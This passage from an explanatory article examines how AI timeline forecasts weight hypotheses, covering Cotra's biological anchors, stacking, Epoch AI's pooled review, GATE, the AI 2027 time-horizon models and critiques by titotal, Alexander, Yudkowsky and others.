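Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one of the listed models is true. If none is, the weight still concentrates on the model whose predictions are closest to the truth as data accumulate. Suppose a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, and the only two models put that chance at 50 and 80 per cent. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the evidence favours the first model by a factor of about 4,700. If the two models started with equal weights, the first now has 99.98 per cent of the weight, and more flips will tend to increase it. The average therefore gives heads a probability of about 50 per cent.

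*Stacking* drops the assumption that one model is true. It chooses the weights that would have made the combination predict best. For each data point, the analyst fits every model to the rest of the data and records the probability p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k) that it gives to the point left out. The weights are then the ones that maximise

(1/n) × Σᵢ log( Σ_k w_k × p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k) ),

with no weight below zero and a total of one. For the coin, stacking gives two thirds to the 50 per cent model and one third to the 80 per cent model. The combination predicts heads 60 per cent of the time, which is correct even though both models are wrong. Yao and colleagues recommend it when the true process isn't on the list, and *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) recommends it to social scientists for similar reasons.

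Stacking can't usefully weight the hypotheses in the compute forecast, because it sets weights by scoring repeated predictions, and transformative AI will arrive only once. Until then there is nothing to score, and with a single data point the formula will put all the weight on whichever hypothesis gave that outcome the highest probability. Stacking would otherwise suit the forecast well, since it doesn't require any hypothesis to be exactly right, and nobody thinks that any of Cotra's distributions is.

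Counting each year without transformative AI as a data point doesn't make stacking more useful. Every outcome so far is "no", so if the same model gave "no" the highest probability every year, stacking would give it all the weight, and would keep doing so until transformative AI arrived.

Forecasters could also score the hypotheses on more frequent events. Yearly changes in the price of computation would test the rest of Cotra's model but not the weights, because all six of her hypotheses use the same price forecast. Stacking the hypotheses would require working out what each implies about the abilities of models at different levels of compute, and the hypotheses were never precise enough for that.

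### Weighting whole forecasts

In a 2023 review, Epoch AI combined entire forecasts of transformative or general AI rather than hypotheses within a single forecast. Eight staff members judged how likely each of five models was to have essentially accurate assumptions and methods. Epoch AI then normalised and averaged their answers.

| Model | What it extrapolates from | Average weight | Probability by 2050 |
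|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Compute requirements and spending | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | The record of failed attempts to build AI so far | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 8% |
| Insights-based model | The pace of important discoveries | 0.03 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a scanned brain | 0.03 | 25% |

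Staff also weighted five forecasts based on overall judgement: a survey of 738 AI researchers, the Metaculus forecast, a forecast by the Samotsvety forecasting team, Cotra's personal forecast from 2022, and Karnofsky's forecast.

Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities linearly, on the grounds that each model starts from different assumptions and the law of total probability applies. It combined the judgement forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, because each already took everything into account. The combined models gave a probability of transformative AI of 8 per cent by 2030, 27 per cent by 2050 and 54 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2089. The combined judgement forecasts gave 25, 57 and 88 per cent by the same years, with a median of 2045.

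Epoch AI warned that the combined dates were sensitive to the weights, and even more so to the pooling rule. For these three years, applying both rules directly to the published probabilities gives a different impression. (The first row differs slightly from Epoch AI's own result because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before combining them.)

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
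| Models, linear pool | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, geometric mean of odds | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Judgement forecasts, linear pool | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Judgement forecasts, geometric mean of odds | 24% | 57% | 88% |

Changing the pooling rule never moves a figure by more than 5 percentage points, but changing the weights has a much larger effect. Individual staff members gave Cotra's model weights from 0.14 to 0.83. Under the linear rule, the weights of the two people at those extremes put the probability by 2050 at 16 and 41 per cent. The pooling rule probably matters most for dates after 2100, where some of the models still have most of their probability.

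The case for the linear rule is also weaker here than for Cotra's hypotheses, because the five models don't exclude one another. Someone could accept the semi-informative priors as a sensible starting point for a person who knows little about AI, and then update on the compute trends in Cotra's model. The list has no "none of the above" option, so normalising the weights assumes that one of the five is right. Epoch AI acknowledged some of this, and said readers should treat the weights as a rough guide to how much its staff trusted each model.

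A weighted average suits whole brain emulation least well, because emulation is a separate route to transformative AI. If either route would be enough, we need the probability that at least one succeeds. With 47 per cent for Cotra's route by 2050 and 25 per cent for emulation, that probability is between 47 and 72 per cent, and about 60 per cent if the two are independent. A linear pool with equal weights would give 36 per cent, which is lower than the probability for Cotra's route alone. Cotra avoided this mistake within her own model by applying the weights to the minimum compute that would be enough. The error is small in Epoch AI's average, because emulation has a weight of only 0.03.

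The judgement forecasts, by contrast, share much of their evidence. Cotra derived her 2022 forecast from the model that already has half the weight in the other group, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review. Multiplying their odds as if they were independent would count that evidence repeatedly, and extremising would do the same to a lesser degree. A plain average of either kind is safer here, and the choice between the two changes the result by at most 3 points.

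## What have later forecasters used in place of the six hypotheses?

Hobbhahn kept Cotra's hypotheses but changed their weights, and Epoch AI's review put weights on whole forecasts. Other forecasters replaced the list with one wide distribution over the compute requirement, or with a single figure from Cotra's mixture. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, instead put weights on whether AI progress is speeding up.

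### One broad distribution

The simplest alternative is a single bell curve over orders of magnitude of compute, with no named hypotheses. The forecaster centres the curve on an amount that seems as likely to be too high as too low, and sets its width by how far off that amount could be. Matthew Barnett, who had earlier called Cotra's range of dates too narrow, did this in 2023. His curve for TAI was centred on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and had a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. If the curve is normal, the requirement has about a two in three chance of lying between 1e29 and 1e35 FLOP.

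Barnett started from a higher distribution, with a peak that one reader put at about 1e35 FLOP. The reader objected that this was too high, because GPT-4 had taken about 1e25 FLOP and two more jumps like the one from GPT-3, at 2 OOM each, seemed a reasonable guess for TAI. Barnett replied that the higher distribution was an upper bound, and that his own view, a few OOM lower, was centred on 1e32. He also thought such a jump was more like 3 OOM once better algorithms were counted, so 1e32 was only about 2.3 jumps away. Both relied on a sense of how much each generation of models improves, which Cotra's list does not require.

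Dropping the hypotheses barely changes the forecast. The table compares Cotra's weighted mixture with one normal curve that has the same centre (about 3e34) and spread (4.2 OOM). It uses the stand-in distributions from the yearly forecast, and both versions leave 10 per cent for "none of the above". The last column converts Barnett's curve to 2020 algorithms, using his rough estimate that algorithms double in efficiency each year.

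| Amount of compute | Enough, Cotra's mixture | Enough, one normal curve | Enough, Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 FLOP | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1e30 FLOP | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| 1e32 FLOP | 26% | 24% | 38% |
| 1e35 FLOP | 51% | 49% | 76% |
| 1e38 FLOP | 72% | 72% | 96% |
| 1e41 FLOP | 83% | 85% | over 99% |

The first two columns nearly match because the distributions for Cotra's hypotheses are so wide that they merge into one hump. Barnett's curve differs mainly at the highest compute levels, where it implies almost no chance that a training run using as much compute as evolution would fail to produce transformative AI.

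A simple curve can also produce probabilities that the forecaster may not have intended. Barnett wanted his distribution of TAI dates to show very little probability before 2027 and a steep rise afterwards, but the curves in the online tool he used couldn't do both. His first version gave TAI a 2 per cent chance before 2030. He later raised this to 5 per cent and then 18, but said the edits mostly reflected a better compromise with the tool and little change in his views.

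In the 2021 post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo offers a way to decide how much probability to put on attainable amounts of compute. He asks what researchers in 2020 could build if they suddenly had 12 orders of magnitude more compute, enough for a run of about 1e35 FLOP. They could, for example, train a vastly larger game-playing agent or simulate evolution. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that every such project would fail to produce transformative AI should put most of their probability below 1e35 FLOP.

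That argument supports a high total more than any particular way of dividing it, and forecasts for the next few years depend on the division. Cotra's mixture puts 51 per cent below 1e35 and 8 per cent below 1e29, which is 6 OOM above AlphaStar. If the thought experiment persuaded someone to raise the 51 per cent to 80, scaling up everything below 1e35 proportionally would put 13 per cent below 1e29, while spreading the 80 per cent evenly over the 12 OOM from AlphaStar to 1e35 would put 40 per cent there.

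### One number taken from the mixture

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes as an input the compute needed to train AI to do every task people do. The default is about 3e36 FLOP (10^36.5), and the permitted range is 1e33 to 1e41. Epoch AI took both from Cotra's distribution.

With the stand-in distributions, the range from 1e33 to 1e41 covers only about half of Cotra's probability, with 34 per cent below it and 17 per cent above it. The default is also well above her median, with 61 per cent of her probability below it. Automating every task is harder than bringing about TAI, which could justify a higher figure, but Epoch AI does not give that reason.

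Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, whereas *GATE* counts "effective" FLOP, with one FLOP at the start of 2025 as the unit. Its explanation of the default also includes no conversion between the two units. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, 1e33 effective FLOP would equal about 2e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and more than half of Cotra's probability would lie below the lowest value in the range.

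The figure matters long before anyone reaches it, because automation in the model is gradual. A setting called the FLOP gap fraction determines where it picks up:

(C₁₀₀ − C₂₀) / (C₁₀₀ − C₀) = 0.55.

C₁₀₀ is the exponent of the compute needed to automate all tasks, C₂₀ is the exponent of the compute needed to automate 20 per cent of them, and C₀ is the exponent of the largest run at the start, 5e25 FLOP. With the default requirement for all tasks, AI can do 20 per cent of tasks at about 1e30.6 FLOP. Lowering that requirement to 1e33 FLOP lowers the 20 per cent point to 1e29 FLOP.

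Using a single figure also loses the connections between Cotra's assumptions. She set higher limits on algorithmic progress for larger compute requirements. In *GATE*, the ceiling on software progress is a separate setting, anywhere from a factor of 50 to 1e8, so a user can combine an evolution-sized requirement with the lowest ceiling. A user who rejects the evolution anchor also can't remove it, because it is now only part of the reasoning behind the default figure.

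Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative, sets its compute requirement in a similar way. *GATE* gives Davidson's median as 1e36 FLOP. His *Takeoff speeds report* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily do virtually all cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. The online version of the model adds an order of magnitude because AGI is a higher bar than TAI. Without that addition, the median is 1e35 FLOP, very close to the median of Cotra's mixture.

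Davidson's main addition was feedback, since AI that can do some of the tasks speeds up the research that leads to the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The online version's aggressive settings, with a median requirement of 1e31, gave full automation by late 2033. Other inputs also affect the forecast. The AI Futures Project later wrote that correcting errors in some key parameters would move the model's median for TAI from about 2040 to about 2030.

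### Weights on the shape of progress

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. It does not put weights on compute requirements. One of its two methods extends the trend in METR's *time horizons*, the lengths of tasks that models can complete. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, and put weights on what would happen to the doubling time.

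The last two columns show how long each shape takes to reach the horizon that Jurkovic and Lifland each thought a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work (about 250 hours), and Lifland's was 10 years (about 20,000 hours). The figures use only central values and leave out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Shape | Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Time to 250 hours | Time to 20,000 hours |
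|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The same time | 45% | 50% | 45 months | 73 months |
| Superexponential | 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | 29 months | 37 months |
| Subexponential | 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% | 72 months | 168 months |

The model runs many simulations. Each one draws a shape according to the weights and most of the other inputs from ranges, so the resulting dates are a mixture like Cotra's. With research speed-ups included, this method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. After they allowed for factors outside their models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

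Lifland and Jurkovic had two main reasons for giving the superexponential shape so much weight. The horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019, though they noted that the faster figure was based on few data points. They also thought that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks was smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.

The main criticism came from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym. Infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, and the authors had picked one without explaining why each doubling should take exactly 10 per cent less time. Nor did the original model allow for any uncertainty about that 10 per cent. The curve also has a strange property. The doubling times form a series that adds up to

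4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. A model that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would pass any threshold by the same date.

titotal found the evidence for the shape weak as well. The recent speed-up could be a one-off gain from training models to act as agents. Long tasks might be harder for AI than the comparison with people suggests, because language models learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

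AI Futures Project, in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepted that its case had been underdeveloped but said it should have given the superexponential shape a probability above 45 per cent. An AI that outdoes people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Skills for long tasks also overlap more than skills for short ones, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less new ability than going from one minute to two.

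The first of these arguments is sound if such an AI is possible, but it only shows that the curve must bend eventually. The probability was assigned to a more specific curve, which starts bending at 15 minutes and bends at a fixed rate. Cotra's hypotheses have the same weakness, since a reason to believe the idea behind a hypothesis may not support its exact distribution. The gap between the argument and the curve is wider here, because a small change in the 10 per cent moves the date by a lot.

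Another correction, fixing a bug that titotal found in the code, moved the median by nine months. All the fixes and improvements together moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent.

### From growth curves back to compute

The group's next model, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the first, largely because its estimate of AI's help along the way was lower. It replaced the three shapes with an adjustable setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, much as Barnett replaced a list of hypotheses with a single range.

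By then the forecast was for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August 2026, a forecast again put weights on a list to estimate a compute requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder in three ways: from time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Each author weighted the three methods, and the model mixed the results. Uplift got the most weight, partly because the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon it would have.

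In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, expected uplift minus one to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The resulting forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the inputs to all three. The methods are three estimates of one quantity, and more than one can be about right, so they aren't rival hypotheses in Cotra's sense.

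Three months later, new estimates suggested a speed-up in AI progress to which the model had assigned a very low probability. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had assigned a probability of less than 4 per cent to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

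They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. Those futures gave a median date of February 2027 for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would make even the best human researchers dispensable. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

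Discarding the futures that don't match is a Bayesian update in which each future gives the evidence a probability of either one or zero. It is only as good as the futures that remain, and here those come from the edge of the model's distribution. A surprise this large is also evidence against the model itself. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its structure was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given such a speed-up a 30 per cent chance. The probability that the structure is wrong then rises to

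0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 45 per cent.

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameters and wrong structure as the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The agreement of most of the simpler extrapolations on 2027 therefore supports the new forecast better than the February date does.

### Judgements, reasons and corrections

| Approach | What the forecaster judges | Where a new reason goes |
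|---|---|---|
| Cotra's hypotheses | Six weights and a probability for none of them | The weight on the hypothesis it concerns |
| One broad distribution | A centre, a width and a type of curve | The centre or width of the whole curve |
| A borrowed central value | Whether to accept the published figure | A different figure, chosen by the user |
| Weighted growth shapes | Weights, the rate of bending and the horizon needed | The weight on a shape or its rate of bending |

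Suppose researchers discover that models trained on short tasks can do long ones well. With Cotra's list, a forecaster might move 10 percentage points from the long-horizon hypothesis to the short-horizon one, which raises the probability that 1e32 FLOP is enough by about 6 points. With a single broad curve, they have to decide how many OOM to lower the centre by, without guidance from the method. The discovery would also favour the superexponential shape, but wouldn't show how sharply the curve should bend.

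Forecasters can correct any distribution over compute as time passes without TAI, though the correction is slow. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2023, the largest runs of December 2026 are equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP in Barnett's terms. Ruling out everything below that removes 17 per cent of his distribution and raises the median by 0.6 OOM. A borrowed figure like the one in *GATE* doesn't change until somebody revises it.

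*GATE* has an optional feature in which investors learn from evidence. They put weights on several curves linking compute to automation, drop any curve that the data contradict and rescale the remaining weights. If they start with five curves at 20 per cent each and drop one, the other four rise to 25 per cent each. But the curves are identical until the false ones level off, so investors learn nothing before then about which is right.

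Growth shapes should be easier to test, since each predicts a time horizon for every new model. With Lifland and Jurkovic's central values, the 80 per cent horizon in November 2026, after 20 months of growth, would be 3.6 hours on the subexponential curve, 5.4 on the exponential and 12 on the superexponential. METR's measurements are too imprecise to separate these clearly, as its wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. A high reading could also mean that the doubling time was short from the start. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* judges that superexponential growth in the 50 per cent horizon is well under way, but much of its evidence comes from software tasks where the AI can easily check its own work.

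Even with a perfectly measured curve, forecasters would still have to judge what time horizon is long enough. Lifland's 80 per cent range for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years. The top of that range is almost 14 doublings above the bottom, which is more than five years of progress at 4.5 months per doubling.

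## How did the weighted forecast fare, and what do critics say of the method?

TAI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check Cotra's forecast against the actual date. In the retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared her inputs with what has happened since 2020, and her median date with current forecasts. He judged her median about twenty years too late because current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, though those forecasts could also be wrong.

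### What held up and what didn't

Most of the premises held up. Cotra expected AI to improve mainly because developers used more computation, which companies would pay for and better algorithms would effectively multiply. Her spreadsheet starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 4e26 FLOP, and Grok 4, released that July, took about 5e26. Some of this accuracy may be luck, because she assumed that such a run would cost $1 billion, but at the price per FLOP she adopted in 2022, Grok 4's would cost about $130 million.

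The exception was algorithmic progress, where Alexander puts Cotra's estimate at 30 per cent a year and the actual figure at 200 per cent. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's study, had found that matching a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation by 2019. Cotra assumed a slower rate than that, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three later estimates for language models that are all much faster.

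| Estimate | Computation needed halves every | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 68% |
| Cotra's model | 24 to 42 months | 22% to 41% |
| Three later estimates, language models | 6 to 8 months | 180% to 300% |

Alexander's explanation is that matching the 2012 classifier was an easy task. Later research found that measured progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, can differ by an order of magnitude from progress on hard ones. The later estimates may also measure something broader than Cotra had in mind. Epoch AI calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because the gains include better data.

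According to Alexander's figures, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that Cotra assumed. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 in that gap. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from faster growth in computation itself, partly because developers trained their models for longer, which Cotra had left out.

### Did the error lie in the weights?

The worked example of yearly probabilities can be used to check this diagnosis. With Cotra's weights and the stand-in distributions, the probability passes 50 per cent in 2048. Raising algorithmic progress alone to a factor of 3 a year brings that date forward by less than a year, because the requirements soon reach her limits on how far algorithmic progress can reduce them.

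| Change to the example, with Cotra's weights kept | Probability passes 50% in |
|---|---|
| None | 2048 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year from 2025, with no limits | 2036 |
| Progress from 2020 to 2025 counts as well | 2033 |
| Affordable computation also grows by a factor of 3.6 a year | 2031 |

The same weights can therefore produce a date around 2031. Alexander's diagnosis is broadly right, but correcting one number is not enough, because the limits must also be removed.

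Changing only the weights could also have given an earlier date. Putting all 90 percentage points on the short-horizon hypothesis moves it to 2036 or 2037. Knowing only that the forecast was too late therefore isn't enough to tell whether the weights or the other inputs were wrong. Measured growth rates show that the other inputs were wrong, but the weights remain untested because nobody has measured the compute requirement.

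Alexander also mentions a 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model, which gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. The update made two corrections. The first, faster growth, moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034 on its own. The second cut the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, based on an estimate that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. On its own, it moved full automation to 2032. The compute requirement is the quantity Cotra's weights describe, and lowering it contributed at least as much to the early date as faster growth did.

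### A rival diagnosis

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective, argued in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the problem was the model's starting point. Cotra, he said, had no good way to tell how far the algorithms of 2020 were from the brain. She had compared human technology with nature's in other fields, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which suggested that algorithms were 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Schneider-Joseph objected that the same comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

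The size of the resulting error depends on how fast algorithms improve. Over twenty years, the computation needed falls by 4.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) if it halves every 16 months, and by 9.5 OOM if it falls by a factor of 3 each year. An estimate that barely changes over that period can't be right at both the start and the end, and a margin of one OOM covers only about two years of progress at the faster rate.

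Alexander replied that Cotra had also judged AI systems by comparing their abilities with those of animals with similar numbers of neurons, which should partly avoid the objection. He featured the comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed the point. A defender of Cotra's method had seen it a few weeks earlier and proposed repeating the comparison with artefacts from 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap with nature stayed constant.

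A wrong starting point moves the neural network hypotheses and the genome anchor up or down together, so this objection doesn't concern the weights either. Correcting the rate of progress may not be enough, because a forecaster can still use the wrong starting point.

In the same discussion, AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that social pressure might have determined the date in advance. On this view, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer sounding reasonable. Alexander answered that she had only one suitable study to work from, and that even adjusting its result in the other direction would have left the date far too late. Ngo pointed out that her 2022 revision found about five ways to shorten the forecast, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so the model did leave her room to change the date.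 He admitted that the suspicion is hard to disprove. It applies most to the weights, because no measurement constrained them.

### Do the extreme hypotheses cancel out?

Alexander also defended the weighted average itself. He wrote that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days (the medium-horizon hypothesis), barely changes the estimates.

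Cotra gives the medium-horizon hypothesis 30 per cent. The hypotheses that need less computation total 35 per cent, and the two that need more, together with "none of the above", also total 35 per cent. The median therefore falls in the middle of the medium horizon's share, and removing similar amounts of probability from both sides leaves it roughly where it was.

The table compares her full list with a version that puts all 90 points on the medium horizon, using the inputs of the worked example.

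| Year | All six hypotheses | Medium horizon only |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | 0% |
| 2035 | 17% | 4% |
| 2040 | 33% | 28% |
| 2050 | 53% | 54% |
| 2100 | 82% | 90% |

Alexander is right about the median, which moves by only about a year, but wrong about the early dates, where nearly all the probability comes from the hypotheses he would drop. The figure for 2030 is exactly zero because the stand-in distributions have sharp edges, and Cotra's smoother curves would leave a little probability there. A funder deciding whether to prepare for TAI within ten years would draw very different conclusions from the two columns.

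The cancelling also depends on her weights. Hobbhahn's aggressive version puts 57 percentage points on hypotheses below the medium horizon and 23 on those above it, so keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis would make the median noticeably later.

Alexander thinks the choice of horizon matters little because the forecast spans about twelve orders of magnitude of growth. But the short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which would take 12 to 13 years to cross at the growth rate he attributes to Cotra and about seven years at the actual rate. Faster growth reduces the effect of the weights in years, but seven years is still a large difference for a forecast of around 2030.

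His claim that evidence has ruled out the short-horizon hypothesis doesn't follow. He points out that models have progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, but those are the lengths of tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizons are about training. If a model trained mostly on short stretches can work for hours, that supports the short-horizon hypothesis.

### Hedging over hypotheses from a doubtful source

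One critic of the retrospective thought Alexander's defence missed the main problem, which was where the hypotheses came from. The critic began with rough estimates made by multiplying several guesses together. If each of five guesses is off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly offset each other and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five, which is often good enough. Such estimates stop working if a single guess is off by a factor of a million.

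The critic added that averaging can help for two reasons. The first applies when several methods estimate the same quantity. For example, someone could estimate how many malaria cases bed nets prevent by using studies of whole populations, or by multiplying the number of nets in use by the cases each one prevents. If the methods err independently, the average is better than either estimate.

In the second case, the forecaster doesn't know which of several things will happen. The cost of fighting malaria depends on which drug the United Nations adopts, so it makes sense to work out the cost for each drug and average the results. Averaging doesn't cancel noise here, and the result is only as good as the list of drugs. If the person who drew up the list has no idea how the UN will choose, the answer is worthless, however carefully they weight the drugs.

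Cotra's hypotheses belong to the second case, and the critic doubted the process that had produced them. The critic's main example was the evolution anchor, more than 90 per cent of which is computation by nematode worms. The computations of individual worms seemed irrelevant to how humans evolved, so including them suggested that the whole process was detached from reality. This doubt would remain even if errors in the hypotheses cancelled out. If an economist forecast growth of 2.5 per cent but gave a 10 per cent chance to the return of Christ and another 10 per cent to the arrival of aliens, a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the other 80 per cent, even if the effects of those two balanced out.

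The distinction between the two kinds of averaging is correct and follows from the law of total probability, but that law guarantees only a consistent answer, not a good list of hypotheses. The argument from the worms is weaker. Strange reasoning behind one hypothesis is evidence about another only if both rest on that reasoning. The evolution anchor and the neural network hypotheses share the estimate of the brain's computing power, but the neural network hypotheses also use measurements of how real networks learn. The worms also matter less if the anchor serves as a ceiling, since counting irrelevant computation only makes a ceiling higher and therefore safer. But Cotra also used 1e41 FLOP as a central estimate, and the worms matter more for that use.

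A reader who shares the doubt can put a number on it. Suppose they give the list an even chance of coming from a sound process, and would say 25 per cent for TAI by 2030 if they had never seen it. With 7 per cent from the worked example, their probability should be

0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 25 = 16 per cent.

Another reader in the discussion preferred not to publish a number. When asked in 2015 to forecast a market for carbon fibre, that reader found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart, and wrote a guide to the possible paths instead.

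### Is the brain's computing power relevant at all?

The broadest criticism came well before the retrospective. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) used a series of invented conversations to argue that the computing power of the brain and of evolution tells us almost nothing about when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

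According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available over time, which forecasters can plot on a graph;
- how fast people learn about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure;
- how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge, about which almost nothing is known.

Not knowing even one of them is enough to spoil the prediction. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

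On this view, biology can't supply the missing third item because machines and brains use computation so differently. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence with fewer total operations. Yudkowsky also compared computation with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts.

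Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast from wattage seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, reach roughly insect-like abilities at an insect's power consumption, and be approaching the brain's power consumption. This is a fair answer to the analogy, but steady improvement with computation shows only that computation is a sensible thing to measure. It doesn't show how much computation is enough, which is what Cotra's weights are about.

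Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about the role of algorithms. Carl Shulman defended treating computation as the most important factor, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while human effort in AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant amount of research effort keeps producing better algorithms. Paul Christiano cited an experiment with chess programs. To win the 1995 computer chess championship, a modern program would need about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used, while modern hardware would cut the cost of that computation by a factor of far more than a thousand. By this measure hardware had mattered more, but a faster computer alone could not bring the 1995 program up to modern strength.

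That last result raises a problem for Cotra's central quantity, the computation that 2020 algorithms would need for TAI. If those algorithms also stop improving beyond some scale, they could need an astronomical amount, or no amount might be enough, even though slightly later algorithms need relatively little. Her weights would then describe a quantity with little connection to when TAI arrives. She allowed for this possibility with her chance of breakthroughs, but only as a small part of the "none of the above" category.

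Yudkowsky predicted progress in algorithms better than he predicted the limits of the existing approach. He wrote that even a modest advance within deep learning would invalidate the calculation if it halved the compute needed faster than every two years. The observed halving time is seven or eight months. In a comment on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, he gave two examples of the kind of advance he had in mind, reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. But he had suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to brain size, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander found that the scaling trends have mostly held and that no wholly new approach has replaced deep learning.

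Jacob Cannell's criticism in the same discussion was milder and has held up well. Cannell agreed that hardware mattered, but thought Cotra had spread her probability over many anchors with little grounding in engineering. People could enter their own weights, but most would look only at the default median.

### A bound on the date

Karnofsky defended the report more broadly by arguing that Yudkowsky had attacked claims it doesn't make. Cotra argued that once one route to TAI is affordable, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so new methods can only bring the date forward. She didn't assume that developers would reach TAI by the training methods she described.

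Karnofsky had already conceded most of the usual complaints. He thought TAI was unlikely to come from one giant training run. He expected narrower systems to spread gradually, and data and design to matter as well as compute. He still found the framework useful for setting limits on what a reasonable person could believe.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
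| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

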